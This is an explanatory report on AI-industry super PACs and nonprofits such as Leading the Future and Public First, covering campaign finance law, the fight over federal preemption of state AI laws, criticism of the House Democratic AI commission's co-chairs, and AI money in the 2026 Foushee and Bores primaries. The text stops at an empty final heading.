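# The September 2026 report that Democrats backed by industry super PACs were writing the party's AI plan

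## How money reaches US candidates, and the two AI networks formed in 2025

On 17 September 2026 the news site Truthout republished an article by Luke Goldstein of The Lever, an investigative newsroom, about the five House Democrats preparing their party's AI policy. Goldstein (2026) reported in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* that their commission was full of members who had received outsized support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. He wrote that the spending "seems intended to shape the party's policy response to AI".

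The support described in that sentence includes different kinds of money. An executive's check and a super PAC's advertisement are separate legal ways to support a candidate, each with its own limits and records.

### Contributions and independent expenditures

Federal law caps direct contributions, which go into a candidate's own campaign account. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, adjusts the main caps for inflation every two years. For the cycle from 6 November 2024 to 3 November 2026, an individual could give a candidate $3,500 per election, according to the FEC notice *Contribution limits for 2025-2026* (Stoetzer, 2025). A primary and a general election count separately, according to the law blog Inside Political Law (2025), so an individual could give $7,000 across the two. Corporations may not contribute to candidates, but a company may sponsor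 a political action committee (PAC) that collects money from its staff. An established PAC could give a candidate $5,000 per election.

An AI executive can give a House candidate at most $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. Each gift equals about 3,570 maximum contributions of $7,000. Giving $7,000 to one candidate in each of the 435 House districts would have cost just over $3 million.

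Super PACs can legally take the larger sums because they spend the money independently of candidates. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government may not restrict what corporations spend on their own political speech, provided they spend it independently of candidates. Later that year, a federal appeals court applied that reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* and struck down the caps on gifts to groups that only spend independently. These groups, known as super PACs, may accept unlimited sums from corporations and labor unions as well as individuals. According to the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs*, they cannot contribute to a candidate. Instead, they make independent expenditures, buying advertisements, mailings and text messages that urge a vote for or against someone.

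Spending is independent when the super PAC and the campaign do not plan it together. A super PAC may praise a candidate on television every night for a month, but it may not arrange with the campaign what the advertisement will say or when it will run. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group that wants to overturn the *Citizens United* framework, argues in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that these rules need to be stronger and that regulators should enforce them better. A candidate can see who is paying for the help even when everyone obeys the rules.

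Because of this rule, candidates don't "receive" independent expenditures the way they receive direct contributions. They can refuse a contribution, but an independent expenditure doesn't require their consent and they can't return it. A million dollars of super PAC support is therefore good evidence of what the donors wanted, but much weaker evidence of any understanding with the candidate.

### Nonprofits, and what the filings show

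A third route is through nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. These groups can spend some of their money on elections and generally don't have to name their donors publicly, which is why critics call them "dark money" groups. But electing candidates cannot be their primary activity. Lawyers have usually taken that to mean it must account for less than half of a group's spending, according to *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, an April 2026 article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI and politics.

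One of these nonprofits, Public First Action, ran advertisements telling New Jersey voters to call Representative Josh Gottheimer and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". An advertisement like that can help a politician a good deal without counting as election activity under the tax rules, because it does not tell anyone how to vote.

A 501(c)(4) can also give to a super PAC. The super PAC must then report the nonprofit as its donor, but the public record doesn't show who funded the nonprofit. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized Public First Action for this, and found that it was the only big AI nonprofit passing money to super PACs at the time.

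Super PACs report the money they raise on fixed dates, some weeks after the period covered. Leading the Future's first filing covered 15 August to 31 December 2025 and was published on 30 January 2026. The filing due in mid-October 2026 ran only through 30 September, so a donation made on 1 October would not appear in it. The FEC names individual donors and their employers once their gifts total more than $200. Super PACs must report large independent expenditures much sooner, within 48 hours, or within 24 hours as an election approaches.

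Because of the mismatch, voters may not learn who paid for an advertisement until weeks after its cost is disclosed. In April 2026, the three super PACs linked to Public First Action had disclosed $3.48 million of spending but only one contribution, of $50,000.

The filings can also lack detail about spending. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a complaint that the Campaign Legal Center filed with the FEC in May 2026 against two of Leading the Future's super PACs. The complaint alleges that each sent more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in all, to two Delaware corporations with mail centers for addresses. If so, the filings show which companies received the money but not which firms made the advertisements.

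### Leading the Future

Technology investors and executives announced Leading the Future on 25 August 2025 and said they had put $100 million toward it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Most of the money that later appeared in the filings came from four people. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million three days before the launch and the same again on 11 February 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million on 12 September 2025. The four gave $75 million of the $80.8 million listed for the whole network in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the researcher Molly White's database of industry spending. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000, and the AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

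Apart from Perplexity's, these were personal gifts. Headlines about "OpenAI's super PAC" obscure this distinction, which became contentious inside OpenAI. Hashim and Irwin wrote in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (October 2026) that Brockman had pulled a $25 million donation after a backlash from the company's staff, and that Conway, a major Democratic donor, reportedly regretted giving at all.

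The lead committee places no advertisements of its own. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* put its independent expenditures at zero as of June 2026. The committee passes money to two arms, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. Each received $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February 2026. This two-party design follows that of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which shares a strategist with the network. In mid-October 2026, a further super PAC, Building the Future, began advertising for supporters of data centers. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described Build American AI, a 501(c)(4), as an offshoot for issue advertising.

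In its mission statement, the network promises to "oppose policies that stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority", or slow the spread of AI's benefits, and to oppose the politicians behind them. It presents itself as supporting some regulation, with an emphasis on national rules. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that its candidates would pass a "strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI".

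### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and the Republican Chris Stewart of Utah, launched the Public First network in November 2025 to counter its rival, which has the same structure. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC, the arm for Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, the arm for Republicans. The network also has a lead super PAC, called Public First, and a nonprofit at the top, Public First Action.

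Press accounts often call the network "Anthropic-backed", after the AI company that competes with OpenAI. Anthropic gave money only to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, and not to its super PACs. It donated $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that neither donation may be used to influence a candidate's election at any level of government.

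Anthropic was slow to disclose the restriction on using its gift for elections. Its February announcement of the first gift (Anthropic, 2026) discussed public education and safeguards but mentioned no condition about elections. News outlets concluded that the money would support candidates, and Bloomberg Government ran the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) that day. The restriction became public in April, when Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Until then, Public First had a reputation for having a rich company behind its election spending.

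The condition keeps Anthropic's own dollars out of the advertisements, but those dollars can still increase how much of other donors' money the group may spend on elections. If a 501(c)(4) may spend just under half its budget on elections, then $40 million spent on public education allows it to spend almost $40 million from other donors on campaigns, provided it can find those donors. It seems to have found some. By 30 June 2026 the group said it had raised more than $80 million, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Most of the remaining $60 million has no publicly named donor.

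Anthropic's employees have given directly to the super PACs, with no such condition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million in May 2026, and he and five colleagues have given about $3.15 million in total, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The same page calls the network "funded chiefly by" Anthropic. That is a fair description of the nonprofit, given what is publicly known, but for the super PACs it is hard to reconcile with the restriction.

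Public First says it wants transparency about the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and rules to address the most serious near-term dangers, such as AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks. Critics suspect that these policies would also benefit Anthropic's business. Anthropic replies that they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, belongs to neither network. It funds its own super PACs on AI policy in Texas and California, and it joins Google in backing another that works on California's legislative races, according to the NPR story *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public).

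### Money raised, given and spent

Published totals for these networks differ widely, mostly because sources count the same money at different points. White warns in *Tech Influence Watch* that adding together an industry's contributions, funds held by PACs and spending on elections would count the same money more than once.

Leading the Future reported to the FEC that it had taken in $50.3 million by the end of 2025, paid out $11.0 million and had $39.3 million left. Of the money paid out, $10 million went to Think Big and American Mission, which were still holding it for the primaries.

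| Figure | What it counts | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Sum announced at the launch | August 2025 | SiliconANGLE |
| $50.3 million | Receipts of the lead committee | 31 December 2025 | Leading the Future |
| $75.5 million | Receipts of the lead committee | 31 March 2026 | Transformer |
| $125 million | What the network said it had raised | April 2026 | Transformer |
| $28.4 million | Spending by the network | Mid-October 2026 | Hashim and Irwin |
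| $80.8 million | Disclosed receipts of the network | Late in the 2026 cycle | Citation Needed |
| $37.6 million | Independent expenditures of the network | Late in the 2026 cycle | Citation Needed |

The disclosed receipts never came near the $125 million that some outlets repeated as fact. Pledges or money held by Build American AI might explain the gap, but the public record does not show which.

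Citation Needed shows that Public First raised $12.9 million and spent $23.3 million. A committee can run up debts, but the gap is more likely due to timing, since the latest donations on the page date from June 2026, while spending is reported within days. The Campaign Legal Center counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors. That total combines gifts to super PACs with gifts to nonprofits, and the Center describes all of it as an effort to elect friendly candidates, although Anthropic's $40 million cannot be used for that purpose under the company's terms.

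### Preemption

Both networks say they want Congress to pass a federal AI law. They disagree mainly about what that law should do to state laws.

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject entirely. This is called preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. The choice matters for AI because the states legislated first. New York's RAISE Act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards, and California has passed its own law, SB 53. Congress had enacted no general AI framework when the networks began to spend, so a bare ban on state AI laws would have removed the existing rules without replacing them.

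*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the industry's argument that fifty different sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage. One advertisement from Leading the Future's side warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that the patchwork hardly exists, because the states that have acted increasingly set the standard for the whole country. That is a fair reply to the complaint about confusion, but less of an answer to a company that objects to California lawmakers setting national rules.

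Public First is open to preemption if the federal law is strong enough. When Anthropic made its first gift, it described the position as opposing preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". Leading the Future also speaks of safety, but its record suggests it would accept preemption with weaker federal safeguards. Common Dreams reported that Build American AI has opposed state-level rules and urged Congress to adopt a March 2026 White House framework that calls for preempting them. Hashim and Irwin describe the Leading the Future network as favoring preemption "without an equivalent federal standard".

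A politician who endorses "a national standard" has not yet taken a side, because either network could support the phrase. The difference appears only in the text of a bill, which sets out what AI companies must do and which further rules states are barred from adding. State legislatures cannot settle that question. The Senate had already removed a preemption provision from one bill before the midterm campaign, and the industry then spent money to influence who would be elected to vote on the next one.

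## December 2025 to January 2026: House Democrats create an AI commission and critics object

House Democrats started preparing their own AI legislation while they were still in the minority. On 9 December 2025 their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which would meet throughout 2026. He named three co-chairs: Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Ted Lieu of California. Zoe Lofgren of California and Frank Pallone of New Jersey joined as ex officio co-chairs, meaning they served because of other posts they held. Goldstein wrote about these five lawmakers nine months later.

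Congress was already arguing about whether to preempt state AI laws. Republicans had tried to do so through a budget bill in the summer and a defense bill in the fall, but gave up both times after objections from both parties, as Fox (2025) reported in *Gottheimer will co-chair new House Dem commission on AI*. When reporters asked Jeffries about preemption on 1 December, he said the proposal "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet", according to S&P Global (2025). A week later, President Trump said he would sign an executive order against state AI laws. He signed it on 11 December, two days after Jeffries launched the commission.

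Trump could not cancel state laws by order. In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. He also asked two advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state rules that conflicted with his policy, but spare state laws on child safety, most data center infrastructure and government purchasing. Only Congress could pass such a law, so Democrats needed to decide what they would accept in it.

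### A party body without legislative power

Jeffries said the commission would build knowledge of AI policy "in partnership with the innovation community", other interested groups and the relevant House committees, according to the announcement from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). He invited every House Democrat to take part and promised "key roles" to those who had served on the previous Congress's Bipartisan AI Task Force, which he accused Republicans of abandoning.

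Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office said in *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the commission would help craft the Democratic policy and legislative agenda on AI, teach other Democrats about the technology, and host regular briefings with people from industry, academia and civil society.

The phrase "innovation community" annoyed critics, who took it as a polite name for the AI industry. Jeffries did mention that community before any other partner. But Gottheimer's office included civil society among the groups the commission would hear from, and Jeffries also said Congress must stop "bad actors" from using AI to harm Americans. The announcement was friendly to business but did not commit the party to a position on any bill.

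The commission belongs to the House Democratic Caucus, the organization of the chamber's Democrats. It is not a House committee, so it cannot subpoena witnesses or send a bill to the floor, and no Democrat has to vote for what it recommends. Republicans controlled the House in December 2025, so a Democratic AI bill had little chance of a vote.

The commission's influence depended on the next election. Fox noted that Democrats might get to write AI policy if they won back the House or Senate in 2026. Several senior Democrats told Courier Newsroom (2025) that they would make a national AI standard a priority for their first year in the majority, and an agenda the caucus had already discussed would be an obvious place to start. Pallone was the ranking member, or senior Democrat, on the Energy and Commerce Committee, and Lofgren was the ranking member on Science, Space and Technology. The critics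 had good reason to care who led the commission, because both members were well placed to chair their committees after a Democratic win and would then have formal powers that the commission lacked.

### The first wave of criticism

The first criticism came within hours, when Shaw and Moore (2025) wrote in *The Democrats’ New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies*, published by the investigative site Sludge, that the commission's leaders were among the House Democrats with the deepest ties to the industry. The article cited tech stocks, campaign contributions and deregulation bills with Republican backing.

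Three days later, Henry Burke argued in The American Prospect (2025) that Jeffries wanted "reconciliation" with the Silicon Valley magnates who had backed Trump in 2024. Burke is a researcher at the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinizes the executive branch. The same day, Heer (2025) argued in The Nation, in *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight*, that Democratic leaders were wasting an issue on which voters wanted them to be tough. On 8 January 2026, twelve advocacy groups made similar charges in a letter to Jeffries, which the Revolving Door Project published as *Letter to Jeffries on AI Commission* (2026).

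These critics drew on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent investigations would be. Burke's employer was the letter's lead signatory, the signatories quoted Shaw and Moore's line about the "deepest ties", and Heer took his description of the appointments from another Prospect writer.

All four pieces appeared at least eight months before Goldstein's article and described different ties. They cited old votes, personal investments and money from earlier elections. At the end of 2025, Leading the Future's two arms were still holding their money for the primaries. Burke mentioned the new AI super PACs as a threat, warning that giving in on regulation would not stop the industry from spending heavily and would leave Democrats who defied it more exposed.

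The 2026 spending came after Jeffries picked these five lawmakers, so it cannot explain how they voted in earlier years or directly explain why he chose them. However, Jeffries and the lawmakers knew by December that the industry had announced a $100 million fund. Donors may have supported these Democrats because they already liked their views.

### Gottheimer's bill, options and crypto support

Gottheimer drew the most criticism. He had worked at Microsoft and was the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee's subcommittee for the National Security Agency and cyber matters. In July 2025 he helped introduce the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act with the Republican French Hill. The bill would require financial regulators to create "AI Innovation Labs". According to Shaw and Moore, firms could use the labs to experiment with AI products under looser rules and without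 the normal threat of enforcement. Burke described the bill more harshly, as an exemption from regulations including civil rights and consumer protection laws. Gottheimer's office presented the labs as a way to test AI projects. It also listed his bills on protecting American AI from foreign threats and on cooling data centers.

The day after the launch, Politico published a remark by Gottheimer that House Democrats "are not against federal preemption bills, if they have appropriate carve-outs", which the Revolving Door Project and its co-signers also quoted. Burke paraphrased this as support for Republican efforts with "minor" carve-outs, which is not what Gottheimer said. The remark is still significant because Gottheimer was speaking for House Democrats in general before the commission had held its first meeting with Jeffries. Trump's order also included carve-outs, so he and Gottheimer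 could have used the same words about very different bills.

Gottheimer had a large investment in Microsoft, but his critics gave very different figures for it. The groups behind the letter wrote of "millions", Burke of "tens of millions" and Heer of more than $40 million. House members report their assets in broad ranges, so outsiders can only estimate. Quiver Quantitative's *Representative Josh Gottheimer has filed a new financial disclosure* (2025) lists one Microsoft holding of up to $25 million and three of up to $5 million each. The upper limits total $40 million, which may be the origin of Heer's number. But the ranges on the House form start at $5 million and $1 million, so the four holdings could be worth as little as $8 million. Quiver Quantitative put Gottheimer's net worth at $42.2 million. Burke's figure is plausible, but that of Heer, who also mistook Gottheimer for a New York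 representative, is probably too high.

Much of this investment is in call options, which give their owner the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Gottheimer's *Periodic Transaction Report*, filed with the Clerk of the House of Representatives, lists four purchases and four sales of Microsoft options on 20 December 2024, each worth between $1 million and $5 million. He seems to have been replacing old options more than enlarging his stake. In February 2025, he and his wife bought between $3.5 million and $16 million of Microsoft options and sold between $2.7 million and $11.5 million, according to *Gottheimer, Who Pushed TikTok Ban, Invests in Microsoft* (Moore, 2025).

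Gottheimer has said that an investment firm makes these decisions. "I have literally no idea what they do," he told CNBC in 2022, in an interview quoted by The Center Square (2026). He has also backed a bill to restrict stock trading by members of Congress, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Dem Who Wants To Ban Congressional Stock Trading Recently Disclosed Having Millions*. His answer is a better defense against the suspicion that he trades on inside information than against the concern about a conflict of interest, since he knows he owns a large stake in Microsoft and would gain from policies that raised its value.

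Burke also wrote that Gottheimer had received "significant funding" from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future later copied. *New Jersey House District 5 election*, a page in Follow the Crypto's database of the industry's political spending, shows that Fairshake and an affiliate spent $242,791 to support him in the June 2024 primary. FactCheck.org's profile *Fairshake* lists him among the House candidates the group supported, and Andreessen and Horowitz among its biggest individual donors.

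Two of Fairshake's main donors did later finance Leading the Future. But the money was independent spending, and Fairshake's purpose was to help politicians who favored cryptocurrency. The amount was also small for Fairshake, which spent more than $10 million that year against a single Senate candidate, Katie Porter of California. Follow the Crypto lists no other Democrat in Gottheimer's primary.

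### Lofgren and the 2021 antitrust bills

Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley and had disagreed with critics of the big technology companies for years. In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved six antitrust bills aimed at companies such as Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. Lofgren, two other California Democrats and two California Republicans opposed the package, saying in a joint statement that the text was "not close to ready" for the House floor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s U.S. House members take a rare bipartisan stance* (2021).

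Axios' *Key House committee clears antitrust bills in middle-of-night blitz* (2021) supports that account. It reported that she and the Republican Darrell Issa opposed a bill to give state attorneys general more say over where courts would hear their antitrust cases. They argued that the bill would lead to repetitive cases in several states.

The Los Angeles Times also reported that Lofgren had received about $180,000 from Google and its parent, Alphabet, over her career. Because corporations cannot contribute to candidates, that money must have come from the company's PAC and its employees. Shaw and Moore ranked her second among current House Democrats for money received from the internet industry over time. Neither figure shows that the donations changed her vote. Many of her constituents work for the companies the bills would have restricted, so a representative of that district might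 well have opposed them without donations.

The Revolving Door Project and the other groups said Lofgren had sided with Google against an AI safety bill in California, and they also objected to her financial interests and family ties in the industry. Like Trump, she wanted national rules, but she called his order unlawful when he issued it. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025), she said a president worried about contradictory state laws should work with both parties in Congress to pass a federal standard.

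### Lieu, Foushee and Pallone

Lieu was vice chair of the House Democratic Caucus and had co-chaired the bipartisan AI task force with Republican Jay Obernolte. The groups behind the letter called him and Lofgren prominent opponents of laws to rein in Big Tech. The 2021 record supports that description better for Lofgren than for Lieu, whom the Los Angeles Times did not name among the five California opponents of the bills. His absence from that list does not show that he supported the bills, since even the Californians who voted to advance them warned that they were not endorsing them as written.

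The groups also complained that Lieu had cautioned against regulating AI quickly and had repeated the industry's argument that guardrails harm innovation. Burke acknowledged that Lieu had called for AI regulation, but said Lieu always added that it must not impede innovation. Burke also said that in 2023 Lieu had introduced legislation written by ChatGPT, which Burke took as a sign of how much the technology impressed him. These complaints concerned Lieu's views, and neither Burke nor the groups named any donation or investment of his.

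Foushee chaired the AI task force of the New Democrat Coalition, a group of business-friendly House Democrats. She had helped write the coalition's innovation agenda. According to Burke, the agenda opposed broad regulation of the AI industry and recommended that Congress "regulate incrementally". Burke also reported that Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, spent almost $1 million to help her win a crowded primary in 2022. Bankman-Fried was in prison by December 2025, so his money could hardly have been a reason for her to please AI companies.

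Foushee was blunter than Lofgren about Trump's order. In a statement titled *New Dem AI Task Force Chair Slams Trump Administration’s Unconstitutional Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2025), she called it "flawed, harmful, and unconstitutional" and objected that it put billions of dollars for rural broadband at risk. She also invited Republicans to work on a federal framework.

Pallone's ties attracted the least attention, and the groups made no specific charge against him in their letter. Burke mentioned a 2022 Pallone bill that would have preempted state data protection laws with a national standard, which Burke considered weaker. At the launch, Pallone argued against "blanket moratoriums" on state AI laws and said Congress should learn from the states, which had passed more than 100 AI laws in the past year, according to MeriTalk (2025). The two positions are compatible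 because his 2022 bill would have replaced state rules with federal ones.

### What the groups asked for, and the replies

The twelve signatories asked Jeffries to appoint members with "pro-consumer, pro-worker policy records" and to give more prominence to people committed to reasonable guardrails on AI. They did not explicitly ask him to remove anyone. Six of the groups work mainly on climate or the environment: the Anthropocene Alliance, the Center for Biological Diversity, the Center for Oil & Gas Organizing, the Climate and Community Institute, the Next 100 Coalition and Stand.earth. The others were the Revolving Door Project, the Athena Coalition, the Backbone Campaign, the Center for Digital Democracy, the National Black Justice Collective and the Open Markets Institute.

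The groups also made an electoral argument, telling Jeffries that regulating AI was popular with voters in both parties and that his appointments would make it harder for Democrats to campaign on it. In November 2025 Democrats had won races in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia after campaigning on the cost of electricity for data centers.

Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) first reported the letter and included replies from two of the co-chairs. Lieu said the commission was focused on passing a federal standard, and that he was asking the White House and the industry whether they wanted regulation "coming from 17 states" or from Congress. Foushee said the commission would try to spread the benefits of AI to "every American", and cited her record on antitrust and civil rights. Neither reply addressed the complaint about industry ties. Lieu's also did little to ease fears about preemption,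 because he was offering companies a single federal standard as an alternative to state laws.

An anonymous House Democratic staffer offered Axios a political defense, saying that simply condemning data centers, as Senator Bernie Sanders had done, might help Democrats but could just as easily make them look one-sided. Axios quoted no reply from Jeffries, and his spokesperson did not immediately respond to questions for *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (2026), a news report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted.

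Lofgren and Pallone served on the commission because they were the ranking members of two House committees, according to Nextgov's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). This is the best defense of their appointments, since any Democrats in those posts would presumably have been invited too. Without them, the party would have written its plan without the two people best placed to block it in committee. The groups that objected to Lofgren nevertheless treated her appointment as Jeffries's free choice.

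Jeffries had more choice over the other three. They all had relevant experience, Lieu from the bipartisan task force, Foushee from the New Democrats' task force and Gottheimer from his intelligence work. That was a reason to include them, but it did not settle who should lead. Jeffries could have kept their knowledge and still added a co-chair known for confronting the technology companies. None of the published replies explained why he had not.

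According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the co-chairs met Jeffries for the first time on 8 January, the date on the letter. The same five Democrats were still preparing the party's AI policy when Goldstein's article appeared in September.

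## March to June 2026: AI super PACs in the Democratic primaries

AI super PACs spent heavily in two Democratic primaries in the first half of 2026. In North Carolina, the Public First network, which says it wants stronger AI rules, spent $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the commission, keep her seat. In Manhattan, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write New York's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Foushee won narrowly and Bores lost.

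### Foushee and Allam in North Carolina

Foushee's primary on 3 March came less than eight weeks after the commission's co-chairs first met Jeffries. Her main opponent was Nida Allam, a Durham County commissioner who had lost to her by 46% to 37% in 2022. Kamala Harris won 73% of the vote in North Carolina's 4th District in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *North Carolina's 4th Congressional District election, 2026 (March 3 Democratic primary)*, so the Democratic nominee was almost certain to win the seat.

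Until late February, Allam had the advantage in money. Her campaign had raised slightly more than Foushee's, and outside groups had spent about $1 million to help her, as Dayen (2026) reported in The American Prospect. More than half of that came from American Priorities, a new PAC that opposes the pro-Israel lobby in Democratic primaries. Republican legislators had also redrawn the district, moving out about 22% of Foushee's 2022 voters but only about 5% of Allam's, according to INDY Week, a local newspaper.

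Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's arm for Democrats, began supporting Foushee around 20 February. Dayen found FEC records of about $270,000 in advertising by the PAC that weekend, and most of the rest followed in the last full week of the campaign. Transformer puts the total at $1.62 million, almost three times what Foushee's own campaign had raised by 11 February. Article One, a PAC with no known connection to AI, spent another $600,000 to support her. Outside spending on all sides passed $4.5 million, making this the most expensive congressional primary in the state's history, according to *Allam concedes tight NC-04 Democratic primary to Foushee* (Zhu, 2026).

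Foushee won by 61,779 votes to 60,607, a margin of 1,172. Allam was entitled to a recount and at first said she would seek one, but conceded the next day.

With a margin that small, the AI money may well have decided the race, but Article One's money or the endorsement of Jim Clyburn, a senior Black Democrat from neighboring South Carolina, could have too. In 2022, about 90% of the $3.8 million in outside spending supported Foushee, according to INDY Week, and she won by nine points. In 2026, the outside money was much more evenly divided and she won by one point. This is consistent with outside money having mattered, although the district's boundaries and the field of candidates had also changed.

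### Ads without AI, and a fight over data centers

The PAC's ads presented Foushee as a progressive who would stand up to Trump and oppose his immigration raids, according to *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, an NBC News report copied by NBC News Clone. The ads did not mention AI. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, said that "AI isn't the first thing on every voter's mind". He said voters' worries about the cost of living and corruption were inseparable from AI, and that his group supported candidates who "understand what's coming".

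Valerie Foushee's campaign had posted a page online listing what voters "need to see on TV", including that she was fighting the Trump administration's "attack on democracy". Campaigns use such pages, known as "red boxes", to tell super PACs what they want in ads without contacting them. Because the pages are public, this generally isn't treated as illegal coordination. The PAC's ads resembled the messages on Foushee's page. That doesn't prove the PAC followed it, since opposition to Trump was an obvious theme for any Democratic primary, but the page does show that the ban on coordination does little to stop campaigns from guiding super PACs' ads.

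AI was nevertheless a major issue in the race because a developer wanted to build a data center on 190 acres in Apex, a town in the district. Nearly 5,000 people signed a petition against it. Allam opposed the project and supported Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a national moratorium on new data centers. Foushee told INDY Week she did not support "a new data center in the heart of our district", but said the decision belonged to local officials until Congress regulated the industry. She said she would use her place on the commission to hold data centers and big technology companies accountable for their energy and land use.

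Allam's campaign made the super PAC part of this argument. At a press conference in Apex, she said Anthropic and Meta were spending millions to persuade people that data centers would bring jobs, and she pledged to refuse money from the AI lobby, according to her campaign's *NIDA ALLAM RALLIES WITH APEX ORGANIZERS TO SAY NO TO ‘AI TAX’* (2026). Her last ad linked Foushee's AI support to the war in Iran, because the US military had reportedly used Anthropic's tools in its strikes there. When Allam conceded, she said "the AI lobby just bought its first seat in Congress", according to NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*.

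Foushee replied that she did not coordinate with super PACs and that "no contribution has ever influenced my vote". As evidence of her independence, she cited her statement urging Anthropic not to weaken its safeguards under pressure from the Pentagon, according to NOTUS's *Iran Is the Closing Message in a Contested Democratic Primary*. The statement shows she was willing to address the company publicly, but she was asking it to keep a position it had already taken.

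Her campaign also argued that Allam was getting AI money indirectly, through Leaders We Deserve, a PAC whose donors also gave to AI-friendly groups. INDY Week named one of these donors as "Roy Conway", apparently meaning Ron Conway, who gave to Leading the Future.

After the election, INDY Week's *Talking with Rep. Foushee After a Close Primary Win* asked whether her one-point margin was a message that she should change. "I don't think so," Foushee said.

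### Leading the Future against Bores

New York's 12th District, in central Manhattan, is another safe seat, and it was open because Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. Bores, a 35-year-old member of the State Assembly, entered the primary in October 2025. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future made him its main target.

Leading the Future opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger version of the bill, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and penalties before she signed it, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future supports the final version and cites it as proof that the network does not oppose all state AI laws.

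After an early ad about state regulation, Think Big, the Democratic arm of the Leading the Future network, switched to attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that does business with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). "It's black and white: Alex Bores' tech company works for ICE," one ad said. Bores has said he left Palantir because he objected to its work with ICE. NBC News Clone noted that Leading the Future's supporters include Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir.

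Public First entered the race on 19 February with $450,000 for Bores, after its rival had spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In one ad, it said "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat. In March each network gave Transformer a poll that supposedly showed its ads were working. The results differed sharply, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, and both networks had an interest in them.

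By early June, Bores had also received $186,000 in direct contributions from Anthropic employees and $57,500 from OpenAI employees, according to Transformer. OpenAI's president was meanwhile funding efforts to defeat him.

One of Bores's opponents, fellow State Assembly member Micah Lasher, suggested in a debate on 4 June that this support would make Bores beholden to the technology interests behind it, according to Fortune (2026). Lasher was Nadler's chosen successor and a former aide to Michael Bloomberg, who gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting Lasher.

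Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, about four points ahead of Bores. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, and he supported a moratorium on data centers (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026).

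### What Leading the Future got for its money

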